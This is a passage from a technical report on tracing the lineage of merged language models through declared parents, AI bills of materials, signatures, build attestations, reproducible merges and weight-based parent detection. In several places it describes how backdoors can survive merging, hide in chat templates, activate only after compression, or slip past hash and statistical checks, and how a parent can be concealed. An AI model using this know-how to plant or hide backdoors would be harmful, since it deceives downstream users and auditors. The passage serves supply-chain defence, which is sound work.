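A required field might help, because most of the reported obstacles are about effort. Required disclosure of parents was among the users' three favourite reforms, and one user called enforcing the existing card format "a small step". Heavier demands would meet more resistance, since 60% of publishers expected opposition to a compulsory standard for AI bills of materials. A rule that uploaders must either name a parent or state that there is none would probably prevent many of the omissions caused by forgetting, but it would not prevent false answers.

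### Models that shaped the training data

Even a complete parent field would leave out most of the models that influenced a modern release. Suppose the medical team had used a large commercial model to write practice consultations and then trained A on them. A contains none of that model's weights, so the model isn't a parent, but A (and therefore M) may have picked up its tendencies and errors.

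Adhikesaven, Sun and Min built ModSleuth to trace the models and datasets that a model depends on (*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, 2026). It uses an AI agent to read the model's papers, cards and code, lists every model and dataset that played a part, then repeats the process for each of those. They first tried to do this by hand, but after many hours on a single model they still didn't have a reasonably complete list.

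ModSleuth found 1,060 dependencies in four unusually well-documented releases that a second AI check confirmed against the cited documents. The best general-purpose system given the same task in a single prompt found 314. A wider count that includes separate investigations of upstream models comes to 1,654. Only 28 of these, or 1.7%, link one model's weights to another's through further training, merging or quantization. Another 350 are operations on training data, such as generating, filtering or rewriting it, mostly by other models.

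Tracing some of these links requires reading several documents. The card for SmolLM3, a small open model, lists a dataset called FineMath. FineMath's card describes a classifier that selected the web pages, and the classifier's card states that it was trained on ratings by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. SmolLM3's card does not mention Llama. The main paper for DR Tulu, a research assistant model, attributes the model's training data to OpenAI models, but part of the data came from a tool that uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. Such links can matter for licences as well as for behaviour.

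ModSleuth finds only what developers disclosed somewhere, so its counts are a lower bound. The four releases were chosen for their rich documentation, and a typical hobbyist's merge would have far less. Adhikesaven and colleagues note that filtering, rewriting and similar operations leave little or no trace in the weights. If the developer doesn't disclose these operations, they may be impossible to recover.

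### What voluntary declarations can support

During 2026 Hugging Face added more features that rely on declared parents. Hugging Face's *Filter Models page by Base Models only* (2026) describes a switch, added on 28 May, that hides every fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized version from the list of models. An undeclared derivative would presumably stay on the list as if it were an original. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) also records a safer way to publish from automated systems, added on 8 June, which helps establish who uploaded a file but not what went into it. Its May and June entries list no new relation types or checks on declared parents.

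Declarations work well enough for broad statistics. *The ATOM Report* (2026), for example, uses declared derivatives as one measure of which open models people adopt. Exact totals are less certain. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the hub, while Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. Alibaba may have counted other sites or indirect descendants, but it didn't give its method.

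For a single model, a declared parent is a good lead. If M's card lists A and B, the company can look up their licences, test results and known weaknesses, and it has little reason to doubt the names unless somebody stood to gain from a false one. The company can infer very little from a blank field. Of the 201 popular models in the audit that declared no parent, 79 (39%) had one.

Declarations are least useful when someone needs to find every descendant of a faulty model. Suppose B turns out to contain a backdoor. If 68.5% of derivatives declare their parent, as in the audit, a search would find about two-thirds of B's children. If each generation declares at the same rate, independently of the last, the search would find 47% of the grandchildren and 32% of the generation after that. It would find a somewhat higher share of merges with several declared routes back to B, and probably a lower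 share of obscure models. The company using M would learn of the problem only if the hobbyist had filled in the field, or if someone recognised B from M's weights or answers.

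## Bills of materials for merged models

Software companies often learn that a component is faulty without being sure which products contain it. The company using M would face the same problem if B turned out to contain a backdoor. Software companies usually address it with a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a program. Standards bodies have extended the idea to AI models. The hobbyist could use their formats to name both of M's parents, identify the exact files, and attach licences and test results. None of the formats has a dedicated field for the merging method or the proportions.

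### Looking up a faulty part

The idea comes from manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists a product's parts and sub-assemblies (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025, *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*). A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program. Suppose the maintainers of an encryption library announce a flaw in version 3.1. A company can search the SBOMs of all its programs for that version and update only the programs that contain it. The maker of a program that contains this version can also publish an advisory explaining that the flaw does no harm there, perhaps because the program never uses the faulty function.

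In July 2021 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) set a baseline of seven data fields for bills of materials: each component's supplier, name, version, other identifiers and relationship to other components, plus the bill's author and the time it was written. Bills only had to cover top-level components, because the tools of the time could do little more.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies published the replacement, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, on 29 July 2026. It has 17 fields, ten of them new. Three of the new fields give the component's licence, its hash (a short fingerprint of a file that changes whenever the file does) and the algorithm that produced the hash. The other seven describe the bill itself, including its version, the tool that generated it and the author's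 digital signature. Bills should now also list components of components. If information is missing, the author should state whether it is unknown or withheld.

CISA applies this baseline to AI software but adds no fields for AI, and parts of the baseline fit M badly. It defines a dependency as a component "necessary for the operation" of another. M still runs if its makers delete A and B, so neither parent is a dependency by that definition. Authors may also leave out files that contain no code, and a file of weights arguably contains none.

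The closest match to merging in CISA's baseline is a footnote about developers who copy and paste code from another project. CISA suggests recording the copied code as a modified copy of that project and listing it as a dependency, so that vulnerabilities are easier to track. By the same reasoning, M's bill of materials would list A and B. The baseline creates no legal duties, but some laws, such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, require a software bill of materials (SBOM).

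### The G7 list for AI systems

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. Its voluntary list of 50 elements, grouped into seven clusters, supplements an ordinary SBOM.

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers | What it would hold in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The bill's author, signature, tools and date, and the relationships between components | The links from M to A and B |
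| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system, its parts, data flows and intended use | The company's product |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, description, hash, training and licence | M, and ideally A and B |
| Datasets | 10 | The origin, content, sensitivity and licence of data | The data behind A and B, which the hobbyist may never have seen |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software and hardware | The company's servers |
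| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, policies and links to known vulnerabilities | Filters around M, and any published warning about it |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics and operational performance | Jailbreak and prompt injection tests of M |

The Models cluster has no separate element for parent models. Lineage, such as the predecessor used for fine-tuning or distillation and any known derivatives, belongs under "model description", together with the model's capabilities and limitations. An author could name two predecessors there as easily as one, but a program searching thousands of bills for model B would have to extract the name from a paragraph of text. The "model producer" element can list the makers of the base model, model A and model B, but it doesn't show who made which model.

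The Metadata cluster has a more structured option, a relationship for a component that is "largely derived from" another. M's bill could use it twice, once for each parent. The wording suits software in which most of the code comes from one earlier project. If M were 90% A and 10% B, an author could reasonably decide that M does not largely derive from B and leave B out, even though a fault in M might come from B.

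No element is meant for merge proportions. An author could put them under "Model properties", which can include hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. The merging method has no obvious place either. "Model training properties" covers everything from pre-training to reinforcement learning, but merging usually involves no training.

### Where a merge fits in SPDX and CycloneDX

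The G7 list describes what a bill should contain. The hobbyist also needs a file format that software can read. CISA names two in wide use, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security nonprofit OWASP. Both now cover models. SPDX 3.0, released on 16 April 2024, added 36 fields for AI models and datasets. According to Rajbahadur and colleagues, the working group started with 103 candidates and preferred fields that real projects could fill in. Ecma International published version 1.7 of CycloneDX as a formal standard, *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), in December 2025.

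| | G7 list | SPDX 3 | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several parents | Free text, or a repeated relationship | A repeated relationship | A list of ancestors |
| Exact parent files | Identifier and hash in each parent's entry | Identifier and hash in each parent's entry | Identifier and hash in each parent's entry |
| Merging method | No element; free text | No field; free text | No field; free text or build steps |
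| Proportions | No element; could go under hyperparameters | No field; could go under hyperparameters | No field; could go under hyperparameters or build steps |
| Licences | One element per model | One declared and one concluded entry | A list |
| Test results | Security metrics | Metrics | Metrics with confidence intervals |

SPDX records lineage as relationships between entries. SPDX's *Individual* defines "ancestorOf" as a link from an earlier element to a later one of the same lineage, such as from a file to its modified copy. A bill of materials can include one such link from A to the merged model and another from B. The merging recipe is harder to place. SPDX's *hyperparameter* describes a list of names and values, which could hold "share of A: 0.5", but the definition refers to settings for training. SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* describes a free-text field whose examples include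 fine-tuning but not merging.

A search of the company's own bill of materials could also miss M. SPDX has a relationship that links a program to a data file it uses. This relationship covers AI models but "does not imply dependency". If the company linked its product to M this way, a tool that followed only dependencies would skip M.

SPDX is strictest about licences. Its AI profile requires exactly one entry for each AI package's declared licence and one for its concluded licence, which is the bill author's own judgement. If the hobbyist labels M as Apache 2.0 despite B's ban on commercial use, the company can record Apache 2.0 as the declared licence and its own differing view as the concluded licence.

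CycloneDX calls lineage "pedigree" and added the feature in March 2019 to describe modified copies of programs. CycloneDX's *Pedigree* shows how an author can attach each code change to the entry, so that a reader can see exactly what differs. The equivalent for M and A would be a list of up to 7 billion small numbers, which nobody could review by eye.

The list of ancestors can hold any number of parents. The definition in *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.Pedigree*, part of the bill-generating tool mix_sbom, covers components that have been "combined with other components". But CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, lists fine-tuning, quantization, format conversion, pruning and adapters as ways to derive a model, and leaves out merging.

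The guide recommends identifying a Hugging Face model by an address that ends in a commit hash, which points to one exact version of its files. This would supply the version missing from Hugging Face's parent field, which gives only a name. But the guide's example of a fine-tune names its Llama 3.2 parent without a commit hash, so anyone who copies the example will also leave out the parent's version.

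CycloneDX also has a "formulation" section for recording how something was made, divided into workflows, tasks and steps with inputs and outputs. The hobbyist could enter the merge as a task, with A and B as inputs, the MergeKit configuration as a step, and M as the output. This would give a human reader a complete record, but software would struggle to use it because publishers have not agreed on where to put the coefficients or what to call them. The guide lets organisations register their own property names, so the makers of MergeKit could set a convention for most merges without waiting for a new version of the standard.

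### A bill for M

The table below shows what a reasonably full bill for M might contain, with invented and shortened hashes. The last column shows whether SPDX 3 or CycloneDX 1.7 has a field meant for the entry. Where neither format does, an author can still use free text.

| Entry | Value | Standard field? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | model-M, commit 4e1a… | Yes |
| Maker | The hobbyist | Yes |
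| Hash of M's weights | SHA-256: 7c09… | Yes |
| First parent | medical-team/model-A, commit b52d…, hash 91fe… | Yes |
| Second parent | roleplay-fan/model-B, commit 03c8…, hash d6a4… | Yes |
| Shared base | The 7-billion-weight base, as an ancestor of A and of B | Yes |
| **Merging method** | Weighted average | **No** |
| **Proportions** | 0.5 A, 0.5 B | **No** |
| **Random seed** | None (a DARE merge would need one) | **No** |
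| Merging tool | MergeKit, with its version | Yes, in CycloneDX's build record |
| Licence of A | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Licence of B | Custom, no commercial use | Yes |
| Licence of M | Whatever the hobbyist declares | Yes |
| Tests of M | Refusal, prompt injection, hallucination and medical accuracy | Yes |
| Training data of A and B | Unknown to the hobbyist | Yes |
| **Share of each parent's behaviour in M** | Unknown without testing | **No** |

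Most of the missing fields would be easy to add, because the hobbyist already has the method, proportions and seed. Someone else could use them and the two parent files to repeat the merge. The last entry is harder to add because nobody can work it out from the recipe.

The proportions become more useful when people merge merged models. Suppose someone makes a new model from 40% M and 60% of another merge, N, which is itself 20% B. If every step is a plain average, B's share of the result is the sum over both routes:

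0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32

A bill of materials without proportions would show that a model is an ancestor, but not whether its share is 1% or much larger. Proportions aren't enough to calculate that share if any merge step uses TIES, which treats each weight differently, so the bill also needs to list the method used at each step.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A software bill of materials (SBOM) helps a company find a problem with parent model B sooner, but it doesn't make the repair easier. The company can't replace B as it would a faulty library file, because B is blended into the merged model M.

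Finding B on the bill also doesn't establish that M has B's fault. A software maker can often tell whether its program is affected by checking whether it uses the faulty function. The company would have to test M, because B's share of the weights is a poor predictor of its share of M's behaviour. For example, a bill for one of Choudhary and colleagues' merges would list both parents in the same way, although only one parent's safety behaviour largely survived.

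A component's absence from a bill of materials is also weaker evidence that a merged model is free of that component's faults. CISA expects recipients of an SBOM to be able to conclude that a fault doesn't affect them if the faulty component isn't listed. If M's bill were complete and didn't list B, the company could rule out inheriting B's weights. It couldn't rule out that the medical team had trained A on text generated by B, unless the bill also covered how the training data was made. It also couldn't rule out a weakness that appeared only when the hobbyist combined two sound parents.

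All of this depends on the author being honest and careful. A digital signature shows who signed the bill and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer could still have left B out. CISA treats the accuracy and completeness of a bill as a separate problem and points to tools that scan finished programs for unlisted parts. The company can write its own bill for M, since the author doesn't have to be M's maker, but it would probably copy the list of parents from M's model card, including any omissions.

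### What a bill is still good for

If somebody announced a fault in B, even an imperfect bill would let the company search its records, find M and test it that day. Without a bill, the company might never connect the announcement with M, which has a different name. A host could also search every bill on its site and warn the makers of every model whose bill lists B.

Hashes show only whether two files are identical, but they do so with near certainty. The company can use them to confirm that the file it downloaded is the one the bill describes, and a host can use them to find exact copies of B uploaded under other names. Any change to a file changes its hash, so this check would miss a compressed copy of B.

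A bill of materials also shows what information is missing. A reader can infer very little from a blank parent field on Hugging Face, but an author who follows CISA's baseline writes "unknown" or "withheld" instead of leaving the field blank. A buyer could refuse models with either answer, or accept them only for low-risk uses.

Finally, an AI bill of materials is supposed to include an ordinary SBOM for the software around the model. This SBOM works as well as it does for any other software, because the company can replace a faulty library in the program that runs M without changing M's weights.

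### Who would write one

Evidence of adoption is thin. Rajbahadur and colleagues tested the SPDX fields in ten interviews with practitioners and one case study at a multinational company. In the case study, the bill covered the company's ethics and legal checklists, supplied parts of its model cards and allowed some automation for outside models. This shows the fields are usable, but the researchers had also helped write the standard. The group that wrote it was also fairly small. Of the 92 people who attended its 82 meetings up to May 2024, only 20 came to more than six.

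*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, reports that several companies sell tools for making AI bills of materials and that at least two open-source projects also provide such tools. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep these bills internally, possibly in expectation of government rules, but they call practical implementation "nascent". This evidence doesn't show how many published models come with a bill, and hobbyists' merges are probably among the least likely to have one.

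The memo argues that suppliers won't invest in bills of materials while buyers don't ask for them, and buyers can't ask for anything precise while nobody agrees on the contents. Its proposal follows the approach of the US government's SBOM work at NTIA and CISA, much of which Friedman led. On the supply side, a public official would convene developers, buyers and researchers and settle the minimum contents within 540 days. Government contracts would require such bills 180 days later. On the demand side, contracts could sooner require suppliers to keep an inventory of their models, data and software and to use it to assess newly discovered risks. The payment card industry already has a similar rule for software components.

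Friedman and Leiserson warn that a list of contents could become an academic exercise if no buyer demands it, and that if buyers make demands without an agreed list, suppliers would have to fill in a different form for every customer. The inventory requirement is also weak because the supplier keeps the data and the buyer has to trust the supplier's claims about it. The memo suggests that contract law and penalties for false claims would discourage lying, provided the requirements are clear.

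They reject the G7 list as a baseline, partly because it is voluntary. That is a weak objection, since CISA's 2026 baseline creates no new requirements either. Their objection that some elements are too open-ended is stronger, and the lineage element in the Models cluster is a good example. Their own draft has 21 fields, nine of them about models. Lineage has its own field for "a model or set of models", which allows several parents, but there is no field for the merge method or proportions.

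A merge should be easier to document than almost any other way of making a model, because a short configuration file contains the whole recipe. The exceptions are merges whose maker kept no record or whose parents are themselves undocumented, and the memo's warning that lineage may be hard to document precisely applies to these.

Contract rules would apply to the company long before they applied to the hobbyist, who sells nothing and has signed no contract. A company that needed a bill for M might ask the hobbyist for one, but it could more easily switch to a model that already has one. Hobbyists who want businesses to use their models therefore have some reason to supply bills. For the others, who have no such reason, supplying a bill has to take almost no effort. Since MergeKit already reads the recipe, it could write most of M's bill automatically during the merge, leaving the hobbyist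 to add the test results.

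## Signatures and build records that can be checked

Anyone who relies on a bill of materials for M has to trust its author. Cryptography can replace some of that trust. Matching hashes show that two files are identical, a signature shows who published a file, and an attestation is a signed claim about how the file was made. Anyone who has A, B and the full recipe can also repeat the merge and see whether the result is M, a check that training doesn't allow.

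### From a hash to a signature

A hashing program computes a file's hash by running every byte through a fixed calculation, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. But the company needs a trustworthy source for the correct hash, because an attacker who took over the hobbyist's account could replace both M and the hash on its page.

A signature deals with this by adding a pair of keys. The hobbyist keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature over M's hash, and anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature shows that somebody holding the hobbyist's private key signed exactly this file.

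A published model is usually a folder of files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for signing the whole folder, developed by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signing tool lists every file with its hash, signs the list, and stores the signature separately so that the model itself doesn't change. The smaller files matter too, because an attacker can hide a backdoor in the template that formats a chat without changing the weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites two such attacks.

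Few hobbyists want to look after a private key for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets them sign with an existing online account instead. It issues a short-lived certificate for that account and records the signing in a public log. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default for models, partly because the log prevents a publisher from quietly giving different users different versions.

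### Who signs and who checks

Some large developers now sign their models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check the signatures on its Granite models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes work with Kaggle, Google's model hub, on signing models automatically at upload under the uploader's identity. It calls this work an integration in one place and a prototype in another, so it is weak evidence that Kaggle routinely signs models this way.

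Hugging Face has moved more slowly on this. Its announcement of a safer upload route for automated systems, *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026), mentions no signature that a downloader could check.

Few users check signatures automatically. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that producers do sign models but that enforcement at download "remains manual". The closest it found to an automatic check is an add-on for Kubernetes (a system for running software on many servers) that verifies a model's signature before the model starts. A signature from the hobbyist on M would protect nobody if the company never checked it.

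A "signed" label can also refer to the distributor's signature rather than the original developer's. NVIDIA's example is a page for Meta's Llama 3.1, and users verify models from the catalogue with NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but users have to trust NVIDIA that it matches Meta's original. A signature on M would likewise identify the hobbyist but would not prove which parents M was merged from.

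### Signing a claim about how M was made

An attestation adds the missing link between M and its parents. The most common format comes from in-toto, an open-source project for securing software production. An in-toto statement names an output file by its hash and attaches a claim about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an OpenSSF framework, defines what a claim about a build should contain. In simplified form, the hobbyist's claim might look like this:

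```
subject:               model-M, sha256 7c09…
buildType:             model merge
externalParameters:    weighted average;
                       0.5 model-A, 0.5 model-B
resolvedDependencies:  model-A, sha256 91fe…
                       model-B, sha256 d6a4…
                       MergeKit, with its version
builder:               the hobbyist's laptop
```

This record overlaps with a bill of materials but covers only the merge. The makers of A and B could sign similar records of their fine-tuning. SLSA (2023) gives an example of a series of such records for ordinary software, starting with the retrieval of the source code.

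The last line of the record matters most because, under SLSA, users have to trust the builder to have run the process correctly and recorded it truthfully. If the builder is the hobbyist's laptop, the company is still taking the hobbyist's word, though it now has a signed statement it could use against the hobbyist later. If a hosted build service ran the merge and signed the record, the company would be trusting the service instead.

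At Build Level 3, SLSA's strictest level so far, the external parameters must be complete, but the list of dependencies is only "best effort". A merge record should therefore name both parents in the parameters and give their hashes in the dependency list. If the parents were named only in the dependency list, the record could leave out B and still meet the rules.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) treats every such claim as true only "as attested by identity A" and suggests organisations decide in advance whose attestations they will accept. The company might accept a merge record from a hosted service but not one from an anonymous account.

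### Whether the formats allow two parents

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) argue in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that in-toto and SLSA can't represent the lineage of a merged model. They say both frameworks treat each step as having one parent and always giving the same output, so a program's history forms a simple tree. But a merged model inherits from every source, and training gives a different result each time.

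The specifications don't support the claim about parents. in-toto's *Metadata Model* defines the inputs to a step as a dictionary of files, each with its hash, and SLSA's dependency list can hold any number of entries. Ordinary software needs multiple inputs too, since most programs combine many source files and libraries. Cesarano and Monperrus themselves list source files, a compiler and dependencies among the things a program derives from.

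The claim about determinism is also too strong. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* explains that SLSA doesn't require builds to be repeatable, partly because some are hard to make repeatable. A developer could use the same format to record a training run, although nobody could check the record by repeating the run.

Cesarano and Monperrus make a stronger case when they argue that the formats leave some things undefined. SLSA's dependency list is unordered and mixes parent models with tools such as MergeKit, so a program can't tell which entries contributed weights unless publishers agree on a convention. Liu and Tsai reach a similar conclusion about compressed models. SLSA has general-purpose fields for the necessary information, but someone has to write a profile that makes those fields compulsory and defines their contents. A profile for merges would need entries for the merge method,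 each parent's coefficient, the random seed and the numerical precision. It wouldn't need a new framework, because in-toto already accepts proposals for new kinds of claim.

The paper's own, broader proposal is for "lineage attestations", signed claims about a model's ancestors that software can verify without revealing trade secrets. These would cover merging, distillation, training, and decisions such as which safety threshold a model had to pass before release. The parties would also have to agree on who attests to what, in how much detail, and who may see it. Cesarano and Monperrus expect developers to resist because disclosure can expose them to liability, and think regulation or contracts will probably have to require some disclosure. For M, whose parents are public, secrecy is a smaller obstacle than the lack of an agreed format.

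### Repeating the merge

An outsider can sometimes check a build record for ordinary software without trusting the builder. The Reproducible Builds project defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, environment and instructions can produce an identical file. Liu and Tsai report that over 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux operating system, pass continuous reproducibility tests.

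The same check works for a merge:

1. Download A and B and confirm that their hashes match the record.
2. Install the recorded version of MergeKit.
3. Run the recorded recipe.
4. Hash the result and compare it with the hash of M.

If the hashes match, M is exactly what the recipe produces from those two files, so the hobbyist didn't add a third parent, train the model further or change any weights afterwards.

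The arithmetic takes two multiplications and one addition per weight, or 21 billion operations for M, which a laptop can do in seconds. Downloading the parents, about 28 gigabytes, takes longer. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. Repeating the training of the 7-billion-weight base on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly 30 trillion times as many as the arithmetic for M.

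Repeating the training wouldn't confirm a build record, because two runs of the same training end with different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that graphics processors add numbers in varying orders, and the rounding errors build up over millions of steps. They propose splitting a model's history into steps that an outsider can repeat, such as compression, and steps that can only be attested, such as training. They don't list merging as repeatable, but merging by a plain weighted average is.

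### What has to match

Repeating a merge requires the exact versions of the parents that were used, so it is impossible if a parent has been deleted and no copy survives. If the hobbyist trained M further after merging, an outsider can reproduce only the model as it was before that training, and the hobbyist would have to publish that intermediate file as well. For a DARE merge, even with the recorded seed, the random draws can differ in another software version or on another kind of processor.

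Rounding is the least obvious condition. Suppose a computer keeps only two significant digits and merges a weight of 1.9 from one parent with 1.1 from another, in shares of 0.7 and 0.3. The products are 1.33 and 0.33. If the computer rounds 1.33 to 1.3 before adding, the sum is 1.63, which it stores as 1.6. Some processors multiply and add in a single step and round only at the end, so they get 1.66 and store 1.7. Real formats keep more digits, but even one different weight in 7 billion changes the hash.

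M should come out the same on both kinds of processor, because its shares are 0.5 and halving a binary number almost never needs rounding. SLERP is harder to reproduce because it adds up long lists of numbers to measure the angle between the parents, and the total can depend on the order of addition.

In the closest available study, Liu and Tsai measured how much such details matter for quantized models. They examined 198 of the most-downloaded model repositories in GGUF, a format popular on personal computers. None recorded the compiler, processor type and rounding settings used to compress the model. Only 19 gave the version of the compression software.

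They then tried to recreate eight files from four unusually well-documented repositories. They reproduced one using only the information on the model cards. After they copied the precision of each table of weights from the published file and turned off the combined multiply-and-add step, they reproduced seven on an ordinary PC processor and five on an Apple one. They never found the settings for the eighth file, which was made with older software. Turning off the combined step did not measurably affect quality in the one model they tested.

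Recreating a merge may require its full settings, as it did for 23 compressed versions of one small model. Liu and Tsai recreated none of these versions from the names of their formats, but all of them once they had the full settings. "A SLERP merge of A and B" is similarly incomplete, because the mix can vary from layer to layer. MergeKit's configuration file records those details, and some modifiers publish it. Bin Adil and Aamir used such files as the known answers when testing their own tool.

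Some merging methods, such as LED-Merging, also depend on scores computed from sample data. Liu and Tsai tried to recompute comparable importance scores from the same text and software version, and none of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. A modifier who uses such a method should therefore publish the scores themselves, with a hash.

A mismatch is therefore weaker evidence than a match, because it could mean tampering or only that the checker used a different processor. Accepting near matches would avoid false alarms but could let an attacker's small changes pass. Liu and Tsai made tiny changes to the numbers representing one word in a small model, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Every change was too small for their statistical tests to distinguish from ordinary rounding differences.

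The company wouldn't have to repeat the merge itself. Liu and Tsai suggest that independent checkers repeat such steps and post signed results to a public log. in-toto can also require several parties to supply evidence for the same step. The checkers have to be truly independent, though, because a flaw in a shared tool could mislead them all. Hugging Face would be well placed to run the check on upload, since it usually stores both parents already.

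### An honest merge of bad parents

If B contains a backdoor that survives merging, every hash still matches, every signature is still valid, and anyone who repeats the merge gets the same compromised M. Liu and Tsai describe a related attack in which a model behaves normally until somebody compresses it, and then behaves harmfully. The compression is done correctly, so repeating it only reproduces the harmful behaviour. An attacker might also be able to prepare a parent that turns harmful only when merged, and repeating the merge wouldn't expose that either.

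A SLSA level applies to one build and doesn't cover the builds of its ingredients, because otherwise nobody could reach a high level until everyone upstream had. M could therefore have a Level 3 record while its parents A and B had none. An attestation for A's training would help only if its signer was honest and secure. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an attacker who controls a training cluster can produce a poisoned model with a valid record.

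The hobbyist could also hide a parent model one step further back by merging A with B, uploading the result as model C, and describing C as an ordinary medical fine-tune. A later merge of C with another model would pass the check, and its record would correctly list both inputs. But neither that record nor C's description would mention B's non-commercial licence or weakened safeguards. To discover B, the company would have to examine C's weights or answers.

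## Working out a model's parents from its weights or answers

Even if the hobbyist declared nothing, M's weights contain half of every change that B's maker made. Anyone who has M, the base, A and B can find those changes with simple arithmetic. When a company offers M only through an online service, a tester has to work from its answers, which give much weaker evidence than weights. The tester can compare answers or look for a mark that B's maker planted before release.

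### Solving for the shares

To check whether M came from A and B, subtract the base from all three models.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus base | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B minus base | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| M minus base | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The question is how much of A's change (*x*) and how much of B's (*y*) best reproduce M's. Least squares picks the shares that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

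(0.2 − 0.4*x*)² + (−0.1 + 0.2*y*)² + (0.2 − 0.2*x* − 0.2*y*)²

Weight 1 gives *x* = 0.5 and weight 2 gives *y* = 0.5. We can check these values with weight 3, where half of 0.2 plus half of 0.2 is 0.2, so the error is zero.

A real model gives 7 billion such equations for the same two unknowns. An unrelated model might fit three weights by chance, but not billions. Rounding adds small errors, but they mostly average out. A sample of the weights is enough. For example, *Stemma*, a research prototype by the developer NagaYu, reads about 98 megabytes of a 15.2-gigabyte model.

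Knowing which candidates to try is harder. If the tester has A but has never heard of B, the best fit gives A a share of 0.6 and leaves 20% of M's squared change unexplained. That remainder suggests something is missing but doesn't identify B, and further training after the merge would also leave a remainder. With extra candidates, the tester may be unable to tell which ones are the parents, because a compressed copy of B fits almost as well as B, and an earlier average of A and B would fit M perfectly on its own.

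The result also depends on the merging method. For the TIES merge of A and B described earlier, (1.4, 0.8, 1.2), the same calculation gives shares of 0.89 and 0.56. It identifies both parents correctly, but the shares don't describe how they were merged.

Least squares can also show which model came first, if it allows only positive shares. Since M is the average of A and B, B equals 2M − A, so without that restriction the numbers fit equally well if someone made B from M and A. That would give A a share of −1, and ordinary merges don't use negative shares. The restriction can't establish the order if somebody deliberately subtracted a model.

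*Stemma* works this way. In four test merges, it found 79% of the real parents, with an average error of 0.07 in their estimated shares. It found every parent of the DARE and SLERP merges but only 58% of the parents of the two TIES merges. It identified no false parents, but four merges are far too few to establish a false-positive rate.

### Testing whether two models are related

The calculation above needs the right base model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find the model's family first. The test pairs each unit in a layer of one model with a similar unit in the other. Fine-tuning barely changes the order of a layer's units, so units in related models mostly pair with those in the same position, while the pairing between unrelated models is random.

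The test converts the match between two models into a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least as well. The p-value is exact if one of the two models was trained with a method that treats all units alike, as standard methods do. A developer that knows how its own model was trained can therefore rely on the result without trusting the other model's maker.

Zhu and colleagues ran this test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B design. For each of the 69 related pairs, the p-value was below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for a standard 64-bit number to hold. The test linked Llama 2 to Llemma, a mathematics model trained on another 750 billion tokens.

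The gap is wide enough for a tester to use a very strict threshold. A host that compared M with 100,000 unrelated models at a 1% false-positive rate would get about 1,000 false matches. At a rate of one in a billion, it would almost certainly get none, and the test would still have caught all 69 related pairs.

A second version of the test compares how units respond to sample text. It works on models of different designs and withstands some attempts to disguise a model's origins. Its p-values are no longer exact, but on the 141 unrelated pairs they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as exact p-values would be.

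Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights. They report no false positives, though one of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which a 5% threshold would have flagged. Chance alone would put about one of 16 p-values below 0.05, so a 5% threshold is too lenient to support an accusation.

The test can't tell a parent from a sibling. M would test as related to the base, A, B and every other fine-tune of that base, so a match with B is little evidence about B in particular. The test also can't show which model came first. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, is not independent of Llama 2 70B, but other evidence is needed to show which was derived from the other. A model trained only on B's answers counts as independent, because it contains none of B's weights.

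### Reconstructing a family tree

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, try to recover both the links and their direction for a whole collection of models. They link models whose weights are close together, since a fine-tune usually stays nearer to its parent than to its other relatives. For direction they use kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of weights *w* with mean μ contains:

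kurtosis = E[(*w* − μ)⁴] / (E[(*w* − μ)²])²

E stands for the average over all the weights in a layer. In the paper's experiments, kurtosis rose almost steadily during broad training and fell during narrow fine-tuning, so among fine-tunes the model with the higher kurtosis is probably the older one. An algorithm then picks the tree that best fits both clues.

The tests mainly used image models, in collections of 105 models from five families. A link counted as correct only if both the parent and the direction were right.

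| Collection | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Adapters of varying size | 100% |
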